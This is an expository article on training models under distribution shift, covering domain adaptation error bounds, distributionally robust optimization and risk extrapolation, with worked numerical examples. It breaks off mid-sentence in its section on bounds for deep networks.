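# Training models for unfamiliar data: domain adaptation theory, distributionally robust optimization and risk extrapolation

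## Training and test distributions that differ

Machine learning researchers usually assume that a model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. Distribution shift occurs when the two distributions differ, for example when a diagnostic model is used at a new hospital. Learning theorists have studied when low error on one distribution implies low error on another. Other researchers have changed how models are trained so that they perform well on the worst distribution in a chosen set, or on shifts larger than any in the training data.

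*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the labels a commercial image tagger gave them. The tagger labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", and included "mammal" for only one of the two. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual interpretation, that the model had learned to predict from the grassy background as well as the animal.

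Three photographs cannot prove that reading. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that accuracy on unusual backgrounds can also drop because a model confuses similar species. Beery and colleagues also worked with images from camera traps, which are cameras fixed in the wild and triggered by heat or motion. Classifiers did worse at new locations even when these images were cropped to the animal, so the scenery is probably not the whole cause. Still, the problem has persisted beyond the models of 2018. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) lists new camera locations as a persistent difficulty, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes background errors in CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn from images paired with text.

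### Domains and risk

A domain, or environment, is a joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$. For example, a domain might consist of photographs from one camera, each labelled with the species it shows. The sources are the domains that supply labelled training data, and the target is the domain where the model will be used. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a distribution over inputs plus a labelling function with values between 0 and 1. For two classes, the two definitions are equivalent, since a fractional value can represent the probability that the label is 1.

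The risk of a model on a domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for the loss. With 0-1 loss, which charges one for a wrong answer and nothing for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples, pooled from whatever domains they came from:

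$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM).

An invented example shows how ERM can select a rule that relies on the grass. Suppose every photograph shows a cow or a camel, in equal numbers, on grass or on sand. The usual pairing (cow on grass, camel on sand) holds for 95 percent of the photographs of each animal in source A and 85 percent in source B. A rule that uses only the ground errs whenever the pairing fails, so its risk is 0.05 in A and 0.15 in B. A rule that uses only the animal's shape errs on 20 percent of photographs, whatever the ground, because the shapes are hard to make out. With equal amounts of data from A and B, the ground rule has an average risk of 0.10 and the shape rule 0.20, so ERM selects the ground rule. In a target domain where the pairing holds for only 10 percent of photographs, the ground rule errs on 90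 percent of them, while the shape rule still errs on 20 percent. The ground is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not in every domain of interest.

### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the standard names for shifts mostly refer to the factor that changed. A change in group proportions needs a third description, as a mixture of groups with new weights. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) presents all of these descriptions together.

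| Shift | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | A wildlife project adds infrared cameras, and a bobcat is still a bobcat |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$, in the pure case | Two users receive the same newsletter and only one calls it spam |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | An epidemic makes a disease more common but leaves its symptoms alone |
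| Change in group proportions (subpopulation shift) | The weight of each group | The distribution within each group | Waterbirds photographed over land are rare in training and common in use |

The medical example follows Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), who reason in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that because diseases cause symptoms, a disease can become more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. For the last row, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the source as $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ and the target as $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, where a group $g$ typically combines a label with an attribute such as the background. They also include the harder case where some attribute never occurs in training, so reweighting the existing examples cannot produce it.

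These kinds of shift overlap, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out. By Bayes' rule, label shift generally changes $p(y \mid x)$ too. For example, the same cough is more likely to mean influenza during an influenza epidemic. The cow on the beach is even harder to assign to one kind of shift, because the answer depends on what counts as the input. In a clear photograph, the animal determines the label wherever it stands, so a move to the beach changes only $p(x)$. If the photograph is so blurred that the model can make out little except the ground, the move changes what grass indicates about the label, which is concept shift. The same move is also a change in group proportions if the photographs are grouped by animal and ground.

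The names still matter because a method can rely only on what stays fixed. Lipton and colleagues' method estimates the new label frequencies from unlabelled target data and an existing classifier's confusion matrix, provided that $p(x \mid y)$ has not changed and the matrix is invertible. Under unrestricted concept shift, there is no such fixed relation to rely on. If every label is reversed in the target, a model that made no errors on the source gets every target example wrong, and the inputs alone can't reveal the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* concludes more generally that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

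### What data the practitioner has

The remedy also depends on what data the practitioner has before deployment. When unlabelled examples from the target are available in training, perhaps with a few labelled ones, the problem is domain adaptation. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and meant for a new user. Her inbox supplies unlabelled mail immediately, and a little labelled mail once she begins to mark messages by hand. The unlabelled mail shows how $p(x)$ differs for her. Only her labels are direct evidence of whether she means the same thing by "spam", and much of the theory concerns how well a model can perform on the target without them.

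Often no data from the target domain are available during training. For example, a developer may have scans from a few hospitals and want a model that works at others. This problem is called domain generalization. The training data usually consist of labelled examples from several source domains, with a record of which domain each example came from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) observe in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that, without target data, one must assume that some statistical regularity holds across the training and test domains. Having several sources helps because a regularity that fails between two of them is a poor candidate for this assumption.

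In other cases the target contains only groups seen in training, but in unknown proportions. The aim is then group robustness, which means low risk on every group, including those that are rare in training. In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat the detection of toxic comments this way, with demographic groups as the domains. They typically judge a model by its highest error on any group, whereas for domain generalization they typically use the average error on the new domains. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assume that group labels are available during training but not when the model is used, so the model cannot simply apply a separate rule to each group.

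Real tasks mix these situations. One WILDS task is to predict land use from satellite images. The test images come from later years (new domains) but the same regions of the world (old groups), and the model should do well in every region. Practitioners have the least information when the training data is a single pooled set with no record of groups or domains. Robustness is still a sensible goal then, but they have to describe the distributions they want to guard against in another way, for instance by their distance from the training data.

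### The worst case over a set of distributions

ERM minimises risk under one distribution. The robust alternative is to write down a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that might arrive and to minimise the largest risk over that set:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the model whose highest expected loss over the distributions in $\mathcal{Q}$ is smallest. Strictly, the inner term is a supremum, since there may be no distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ that reaches the largest value. $\mathcal{Q}$ is called the uncertainty set. Krueger and colleagues call it a perturbation set, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls it an ambiguity set.

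The choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ is an assumption about which distributions the model may face at test time. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the objective is ordinary expected loss. If it contains every distribution, the worst case puts all its probability on a single example that the model gets wrong. Every model that makes any error then has a worst-case 0-1 risk of one, so the objective is the same for good and bad models. Useful choices lie between these extremes. A common one is a ball, meaning all distributions within a fixed distance of the training distribution, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that a ball can include implausible distributions and produce overly pessimistic models. With a single source domain, researchers often hold $p(y \mid x)$ fixed and let only $p(x)$ vary within the ball, which builds the covariate-shift assumption into $\mathcal{Q}$.

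This protection covers only the distributions in $\mathcal{Q}$. If a model's largest risk over $\mathcal{Q}$ is 0.15, its risk is at most 0.15 on any target in $\mathcal{Q}$, but it could be higher on a target outside $\mathcal{Q}$.

### Mixtures and extrapolations

Several source domains suggest a set of distributions made up of their mixtures. If $R_1, \dots, R_m$ are the risks on $m$ sources, the weighted sum $\sum_e \lambda_e R_e$ is a convex combination when the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Because risk is linear in the distribution, this sum equals the risk on a real domain, the mixture of the sources in those proportions. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst mixture has the same risk as the worst single source, a fact group DRO relies on.

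In the example of cows and camels, mixtures of A and B cover every pairing rate from 85 to 95 percent. The ground rule's largest risk over that range is 0.15, which is still lower than the shape rule's 0.20. A learner that minimizes the largest risk over all mixtures therefore chooses the ground rule, as ERM does, and fails on the same beach.

An affine combination keeps the weights summing to one but lets some of them be negative. With a weight of −1 on A and 2 on B, the pairing rate becomes 2 × 85 − 95 = 75 percent, and the ground rule's risk becomes 2 × 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.25. The shape rule's risk stays at 0.20, which is now the lower of the two. A domain could plausibly have a pairing rate of 75 percent, which lies outside the range that the sources span, in the direction in which they already differ. Risk extrapolation (REx) builds on such combinations. Its minimax form also sets a lower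 bound on the weights, because without one any difference between the risks could be multiplied without limit.

Negative weights can produce impossible probabilities. Weights of −10 on A and 11 on B give a pairing rate of −15 percent and an "error rate" of 1.15 for the ground rule, which no collection of photographs can have. Krueger and colleagues call the result a quasidistribution, whose probabilities sum to one although some are negative. They allow quasidistributions into the set and leave open how the negative probabilities affect optimization.

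More basically, extrapolation covers only the kinds of difference found among the sources. If A and B contain only daylight photographs, any weighted combination of them gives a night photograph a probability of zero. Using an affine set therefore assumes that the test data will differ from the training data in the same ways that the sources differ from each other, but to a greater degree.

### The class of models

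All of these objectives take a minimum over a hypothesis class, the set of functions from which training can choose. The class in the example had two members, and a neural network's class contains every function that some setting of its weights can produce. Learning theorists often measure the richness of a class by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that can be placed so that the class contains a function for every assignment of two labels to them. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of three, because no placement of four points allows all sixteen labellings. A finite VC dimension limits how much the error on a large sample can differ from the true error on the same domain, and Ben-David and colleagues use it in their bound on target error.

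Many modern neural networks are overparameterized, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly. Such a model can reach zero loss on every group at once, and Sagawa and colleagues point out that it is then optimal for both the average and the worst-group training loss. The same holds for any uncertainty set that only reweights the training examples, even with negative weights, since zero times any weight is zero. Two networks that both fit the data perfectly can still behave quite differently on the beach, but the training objective, robust or not, gives no reason to prefer one of them.

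## How to bound the error on a new domain

A developer with labelled source data but only unlabelled target data can measure a classifier's error on the source and wants an upper bound on its error on the target. Ben-David and colleagues derived such bounds for binary classification with 0-1 loss. Here, $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and the target, and $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ are the proportions of source and target inputs on which $h$ and $h'$ disagree.

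Their first bound is

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S,D_T) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S-f_T|,\; \mathbb{E}_{D_T}|f_S-f_T|\big\}.$$

Here $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the input distributions, $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the labelling functions, and $d_1$ is twice the total variation distance:

$$d_1(D_S,D_T) = 2\sup_{B}\big|\Pr\nolimits_{D_S}[B]-\Pr\nolimits_{D_T}[B]\big|,$$

where $B$ ranges over all measurable sets of inputs. The last term covers concept shift, and $d_1$ covers a change in the distribution of inputs.

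Nobody can estimate $d_1$ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, two samples of photographs from the same camera will usually have no photograph in common. The set of photographs in one sample then has frequency one in that sample and zero in the other, so the distance between the samples takes its largest possible value. The distance is also too strict, because $B$ includes sets on which no classifier under consideration could err. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) finds that the last term of such bounds can also be undefined. If each domain contains inputs that the other lacks, $f_S$ is arbitrary on some target inputs and $f_T$ on some source inputs, so neither expectation has a definite value.

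### Estimating a divergence with a classifier

Ben-David and colleagues deal with both defects of $d_1$ by comparing the domains only on sets that a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ can pick out. The H-divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)=2\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr\nolimits_{D_S}[h(x)=1]-\Pr\nolimits_{D_T}[h(x)=1]\big|.$$

The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence never exceeds $d_1$. If $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension, the divergence measured on two samples converges to its true value as the samples grow.

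A developer can compute the sample value by solving a different classification task. She labels every source example 0 and every target example 1, ignoring what the examples show, and looks for the member of $\mathcal{H}$ that best tells the two apart. Suppose a classifier answers 1 on a fraction $a$ of the source examples and a fraction $b$ of the target examples. Its balanced error, which averages its error rates on the two sets, is $(a + 1 - b)/2$. One minus twice that error is $b-a$, the difference that appears in the definition. So if $\mathcal{H}$ contains the opposite of each of its members,

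$$\hat d_{\mathcal H} = 2\,\big(1 - 2\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{err}(h)\big).$$

The divergence ranges from 0, when no member of $\mathcal{H}$ can tell the domains apart better than chance, to 2, when some member separates them perfectly.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, the precursor from 2006, put this divergence straight into a bound. Sampling terms aside, they limited the target error to $\epsilon_S(h) + d_{\mathcal H} + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the ideal joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any one member of $\mathcal{H}$ can reach:

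$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_T(h)\big].$$

(It has nothing to do with the mixture weights $\lambda_e$ of the previous section.)

That bound is false as stated, and the cows and camels give a counterexample. Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain only the ground rule and the shape rule, and suppose the usual pairing of animal and ground holds for 90 percent of source photographs and 10 percent of target photographs. Suppose also that the shape rule is wrong on 20 percent of photographs in each domain, equally often for both animals and independently of the ground. In both domains half the photographs show grass and half look cow-shaped, so $d_{\mathcal H}$ is zero. The shape rule has the smallest joint error, $\lambda = 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40$. The 2006 bound on the ground rule's target error is therefore 0.10 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.50, but the actual error is 0.90.

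### Disagreement between classifiers

What does change in the example is how often the two rules disagree. On the source exactly one of them is wrong on 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26 percent of photographs, and on the target the figure is 74 percent. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, corrected the theorem by measuring this kind of change. The H∆H-divergence is

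$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\epsilon_S(h,h')-\epsilon_T(h,h')\big|.$$

The name comes from the symmetric difference: $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ contains, for each pair in $\mathcal{H}$, the function that equals 1 exactly where the pair disagrees.

The proof of the corrected bound uses the triangle inequality for disagreement. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. If $h^*$ is right on an input and $h$ agrees with it, then $h$ is right too, so the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree.

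$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon_T(h) &\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h,h^*) \\
&\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_S(h,h^*) + \big|\epsilon_T(h,h^*)-\epsilon_S(h,h^*)\big| \\
&\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} \\
&\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} \\
&= \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + \lambda.
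\end{aligned}
$$

The first line applies the triangle inequality on the target. The second line replaces the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ on the target with their disagreement on the source, and adds the difference between the two. That difference is at most half the divergence, because the divergence is defined by the worst pair of hypotheses in the class. The triangle inequality on the source then bounds $\epsilon_S(h,h^*)$ by the sum of the source errors of $h$ and $h^*$, and the source and target errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

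For the ground rule, the bound is now 0.10 + 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.98, which is valid and close to the true target error of 0.90. For the shape rule, it is 0.20 + 0.48 + 0.40 = 1.08, which is useless, since the rule errs on only 20 percent of the target. The divergence is the same for every classifier in the class, so the ground rule's instability raises the shape rule's bound too. The bound is also lower for the ground rule, even though the shape rule makes fewer errors on the target.

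A large $\lambda$ means that every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, including one trained on the source, does badly on at least one of the two domains. The source data can still be useful. Blitzer and colleagues point out that if every label is reversed in the target, the source still completely determines the target labelling for anyone who knows about the reversal.

### Why the estimate is not a certificate

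Suppose the best domain classifier a developer can train has a balanced error of 30 percent. The estimated divergence is then 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. If the source error is 0.05 and she believes $\lambda$ is 0.02, the estimated limit on the target error is 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.47.

She cannot rely on 0.47 as an upper limit, because the formula uses the smallest error achievable in $\mathcal{H}$ and training may not find it. For linear classifiers on arbitrary distributions, even approximating that error is NP-hard, so practitioners minimise a convex surrogate instead. If some linear classifier could separate the domains with 20 percent error, the divergence would be 1.2 and the limit 0.67. Moreover, for linear classifiers $d_{\mathcal H}$ is no larger than $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$. The trained classifier therefore gives a lower bound on $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, but the theorem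 requires an upper bound.

The 0.02 is no more reliable, because estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues observe that a developer with enough of this data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments, they assume that $\lambda$ is negligible.

Sampling error adds a third gap. With $m'$ unlabelled examples from each domain and a class of VC dimension $v$, the theorem adds

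$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

and then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. A linear classifier over 1,600 word features has a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled examples per domain and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is about 9.7, for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 98 million examples per domain. The proof really needs only half of this term, since the divergence enters the bound halved, but 4.9 is no more use than 9.7.

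The estimated divergence can still help compare options. In 2006 Ben-David and colleagues studied a part-of-speech tagger trained on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and used on biomedical abstracts. They compared the original set of about 3 million features with two 200-dimensional projections, one random and one from structural correspondence learning, which represents words by how they co-occur with features common in both domains.

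| Representation | Training loss on the source | Estimated divergence | Tagging error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

The random projection made the domains hard to distinguish but discarded information the tagger needed. The representation with both low loss and low divergence had the lowest target error, as the theory suggests. However, three representations on one task are weak evidence. Even a representation with low loss and low divergence can fail if $\lambda$ is large, as the next section explains.

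### Combining source and target labels

Often the developer has a few target labels as well. Suppose she has $m_T$ labelled target examples and $m_S$ labelled source examples, $m$ in all, and let $\beta = m_T/m$. She can minimise a weighted error,

$$\hat\epsilon_\alpha(h) = \alpha\,\hat\epsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\epsilon_S(h),$$

where the hats denote error rates on the samples. The weight $\alpha$ need not equal $\beta$. Setting $\alpha=1$ ignores the source, and $\alpha=0$ ignores the target labels.

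For the classifier $\hat h$ that minimises this error, Ben-David and colleagues prove, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon_T(\hat h) \le \epsilon_T(h_T^*) &+ 4\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2(m+1))+2\log(8/\delta)}{m}} \\
&+ 2(1-\alpha)A,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $h_T^*$ is the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ for the target and $A$ is half the estimated H∆H-divergence plus its sampling term plus $\lambda$. The square root containing $\alpha$ is smallest, and equal to one, when $\alpha=\beta$, so that every example counts equally. Moving weight towards the target makes the estimate noisier but shrinks the penalty $2(1-\alpha)A$ for relying on the wrong domain. The factor 2 arises because the proof passes between weighted error and target error twice, once for $\hat h$ and once for $h_T^*$.

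Constants and logarithms aside, the best $\alpha$ minimises

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{m}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}} + (1-\alpha)A.$$

Starting at $\alpha=1$, shifting a little weight to the source reduces the sampling error at the rate $\sqrt{v/m_T}$ and raises the penalty at the rate $A$. The shift lowers the bound only if $\sqrt{v/m_T} > A$, or equivalently $m_T < v/A^2$. With $v = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. Above it, the bound is lowest when the source data are ignored, even if the supply of source data is infinite.

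Below the threshold, the best weight is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{m_T}{m_T+m_S}\left(1+\frac{m_S}{\sqrt{(v/A^2)(m_S+m_T)-m_S m_T}}\right).$$

For 1,000 target and 2,500 source examples, this gives an $\alpha^*$ of about 0.53, although target examples make up only 29 percent of the data. Ben-David and colleagues also describe a second threshold, below which the source sample should be ignored. Their formula doesn't quite support this, because $\alpha^*$ comes close to 1 when the source sample is small but stays below 1 whenever $m_T$ is less than $v/A^2$.

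### The Amazon reviews

Blitzer and colleagues, and later Ben-David and colleagues, compared this trade-off with the behaviour of real classifiers. The classifiers had to decide whether an Amazon review was positive (four or five stars) or negative (one or two). The target domain was apparel, and the sources were books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. Vocabulary varies widely between products, but a single classifier that weights praise and complaint words sensibly should do well on all of them, so the researchers neglected $\lambda$.

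They represented each review by the counts of frequent words and word pairs and trained linear classifiers with different values of $\alpha$. In place of $A$ they used a distance computed from the loss of a linear domain classifier. In the 2007 version, this distance runs from 0 for indistinguishable domains to 1 for domains that the classifier separates cleanly. The thresholds in the table below come from substituting each distance for $A$ in $v/A^2$.

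| Source | Estimated distance from apparel | Target examples above which the bound favours ignoring the source |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.780 | about 2,600 |
| DVDs | 0.715 | about 3,130 |
| Electronics | 0.447 | about 8,000 |
| Kitchen | 0.336 | about 14,200 |

Blitzer and colleagues varied one quantity at a time. They first changed the source domain, using 2,500 source and 1,000 target examples throughout. Then, with DVDs as the source, they varied the target sample from 250 to 2,000 examples, and finally the source sample from 250 to 2,500. Test error, like the bound, was roughly convex in $\alpha$, and the $\alpha$ that minimised the bound also gave a low test error. More distant sources led to higher error. More target data lowered the error and raised the best $\alpha$, and with 2,500 target examples the source data helped little.

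The researchers say that their curves do not estimate the size of the error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone is well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. They also point out that choosing a separate complexity constant for each curve would have let them put the minimum anywhere, so they used one constant for all of them, which makes the agreement in shape more convincing. Still, the comparison covers only one target, four sources and linear models, so 3,130 is best treated as an order of magnitude. The threshold is proportional to the inverse square of $A$, so underestimating $A$ by half makes the threshold four times too high.

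### Several sources

With $N$ sources, the developer chooses a weight $\alpha_j$ for each, and the weights sum to one. If source $j$ supplies a fraction $\beta_j$ of the $m$ labelled examples, the sampling error grows with $\sqrt{\sum_j \alpha_j^2/\beta_j}\,\sqrt{v/m}$, which is smallest when the weights match the amounts of data. Ben-David and colleagues give two ways to account for the difference between the sources and the target. One compares the target with each source separately:

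$$\epsilon_T(\hat h) \le \epsilon_T(h_T^*) + \text{sampling term} + \sum_{j}\alpha_j\big(2\lambda_j + d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_j,D_T)\big),$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the ideal joint error for source $j$ and the target. The other compares the target with the weighted mixture $D_\alpha$ of the sources:

$$\epsilon_T(\hat h) \le \epsilon_T(h_T^*) + \text{sampling term} + 2\gamma_\alpha + d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_\alpha,D_T),$$

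where $\gamma_\alpha$ is the smallest value of $\epsilon_T(h)+\sum_j\alpha_j\epsilon_j(h)$ that one classifier can reach.

The mixture's divergence is at most the weighted average of the separate divergences, because differences of opposite sign can cancel. But $\gamma_\alpha$ is at least the weighted average of the $\lambda_j$, because the combined bound uses one classifier for all sources, while the pairwise bound can use a different one for each.

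Blitzer and colleagues illustrate the gain with the task of predicting a person's sex from height. One source contains only men and the other only women, women outnumber men in the training data, and the target has a larger share of men. A classifier trained on the pooled data therefore puts the dividing height in the wrong place. Weighting the sources in the target's proportions corrects the dividing height and makes the combined divergence zero. The pairwise divergences stay large because neither source alone resembles the target. Group DRO, covered later, guards against all such mixtures without requiring the right one to be identified.

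### Discrepancy distance

The H∆H-divergence works only for 0-1 loss. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalised it to a loss $L$ such as those of regression. Their discrepancy distance is

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(D_S,D_T)=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_S}L(h(x),h'(x))-\mathbb{E}_{D_T}L(h(x),h'(x))\big|.$$

For 0-1 loss, the discrepancy distance equals half the H∆H-divergence. Mansour and colleagues estimate it with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit random signs assigned to the sample points. This can give tighter bounds than the VC dimension, which ignores the data.

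They also rearranged the bound. Let $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ be the best classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ for the source and the target. For 0-1 loss their result is

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le \epsilon_T(h_T^*)+\epsilon_S(h,h_S^*)+\mathrm{disc}(D_S,D_T)+\epsilon_S(h_S^*,h_T^*).$$

Suppose the two domains have identical inputs and labels, and the best classifier misclassifies 10 percent of the inputs. For that classifier the new bound gives 0.10, which is exact. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives 0.10 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.30, because it counts the same unavoidable error three times. Neither bound is always tighter. In the example of cows and camels, the new bound is tighter for the ground rule (0.94 against 0.98) but looser for the shape rule (1.20 against 1.08). Computing the new bound also requires target labels, in this case to measure how far $h_T^*$ is from $h_S^*$.

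The discrepancy also suggests a training method, which is to weight the source examples to minimize their discrepancy from the unlabelled target sample, then train on the weighted examples. For 0-1 loss, Mansour and colleagues write this minimization as a linear program. When the inputs are points on a line and the classifiers are thresholds, the solution gives each labelled source point a weight equal to the share of target points between it and the next source point. Reweighting cannot make up for gaps in the source data, so if an interval contains 30 percent of the target points and no source points, the discrepancy is at least 0.30 whatever the weights.

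### Transfer exponents

All the bounds so far add a fixed amount for the difference between the domains, and more source data cannot reduce it. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) shows that such bounds can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the classifiers are thresholds on a line, with source inputs uniform on $[0,2]$, target inputs uniform on $[0,1]$ and the true threshold at ½ in both domains. A learned threshold misclassifies the inputs between itself and ½. If it lies within $[0,1]$, these inputs are twice as probable under the target as under the source, and for thresholds beyond 1 the ratio is smaller. The target error is therefore at most twice the source error, so enough source data can bring both arbitrarily close to zero.

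The rate at which a threshold disagrees with the true one changes by at most ¼ between the source and the target. For two arbitrary thresholds, the disagreement rate can change by as much as ½, because the thresholds at 0 and 1 disagree on every target input but on only half the source inputs. With a source error of 0.01, the target error is at most 0.02, while the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 0.51.

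Hanneke and Kpotufe replace the sum with a ratio. Let $\mathcal{E}_S(h)$ and $\mathcal{E}_T(h)$ be the excess errors of $h$, meaning its error minus the lowest error in $\mathcal{H}$ on that domain. A number $\rho>0$ is a transfer exponent from source to target if some constant $C$ satisfies

$$C\cdot\mathcal{E}_S(h)\ge \mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho}\quad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal H.$$

In the example, $\rho=1$ and $C=2$. With $\rho=2$ and $C=1$, a classifier whose excess error on the source is 0.01 might have an excess error of 0.1 on the target. Large exponents arise when the source has few inputs near the true boundary, so that misplacing the boundary adds little error on the source but much more on the target. Transfer from target to source may then be easy, and a symmetric distance cannot express this difference between the two directions. Exponents below 1 also occur, for instance when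 the source inputs are concentrated near the boundary. Source examples are then more informative than the same number of target examples.

For $n_S$ source labels and $n_T$ target labels, the lowest excess target error that any method can guarantee is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{v}{n_S}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_S)\rho}},\;\left(\frac{v}{n_T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_T}}\right\}.$$

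The exponents $\beta_S$ and $\beta_T$ (unrelated to the data shares $\beta_j$ above) lie between 0 and 1 and are larger when label noise does less harm. When both are near 1 and $\rho=2$, and ignoring $v$, 10,000 source examples help about as much as 100 target examples. Because of the minimum, a learner could reach the best rate from one of the two samples alone. A developer doesn't need to know which one, because Hanneke and Kpotufe's method comes within logarithmic factors of the optimal rate without needing the value of $\rho$. It minimises the source error among classifiers whose error on the target sample is statistically close to the best.

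This changes how to interpret the 3,130 threshold. With a finite transfer exponent, enough source data will be more useful than any fixed target sample, so the advice to ignore an infinite source holds only if the best source classifier differs from the best target classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe mostly assume no such difference. When there is one, their bound for learning from the source adds the best source classifier's excess target error, which again limits how useful source data can be.

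Adapting to an unknown $\rho$ becomes harder when the developer must also choose the hypothesis class. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) constructs cases where no procedure can match the rate available to someone who knows the distributions, and the gap between the two rates can be arbitrarily large.

### Bounds for deep networks

A deep network's VC dimension is far above 1,601, so the sampling terms above are too large to give a useful bound. Proving a useful bound for a deep network is difficult even when the training and test data come from the same distribution. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an upper bound of 0.498 on the error of a ResNet-50 image classifier whose test error is 0.239. An earlier method gave a bound of 1.406.

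Under shift, the most useful numbers come from a bound that gives up the guarantee for all classifiers at once. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, fix the trained network $h$ and define

$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h').$$

If $y^*$ is the true labelling function, then $\epsilon_T(h)=\epsilon_S(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$ by definition. Since $y^*$ is unknown on the target, they train a critic $h'$, a linear classifier on the network's own features, to agree with $h$ on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. They then assume that the critic is at least as unfavourable to $h$ as the truth is, $\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,h')$, and obtain

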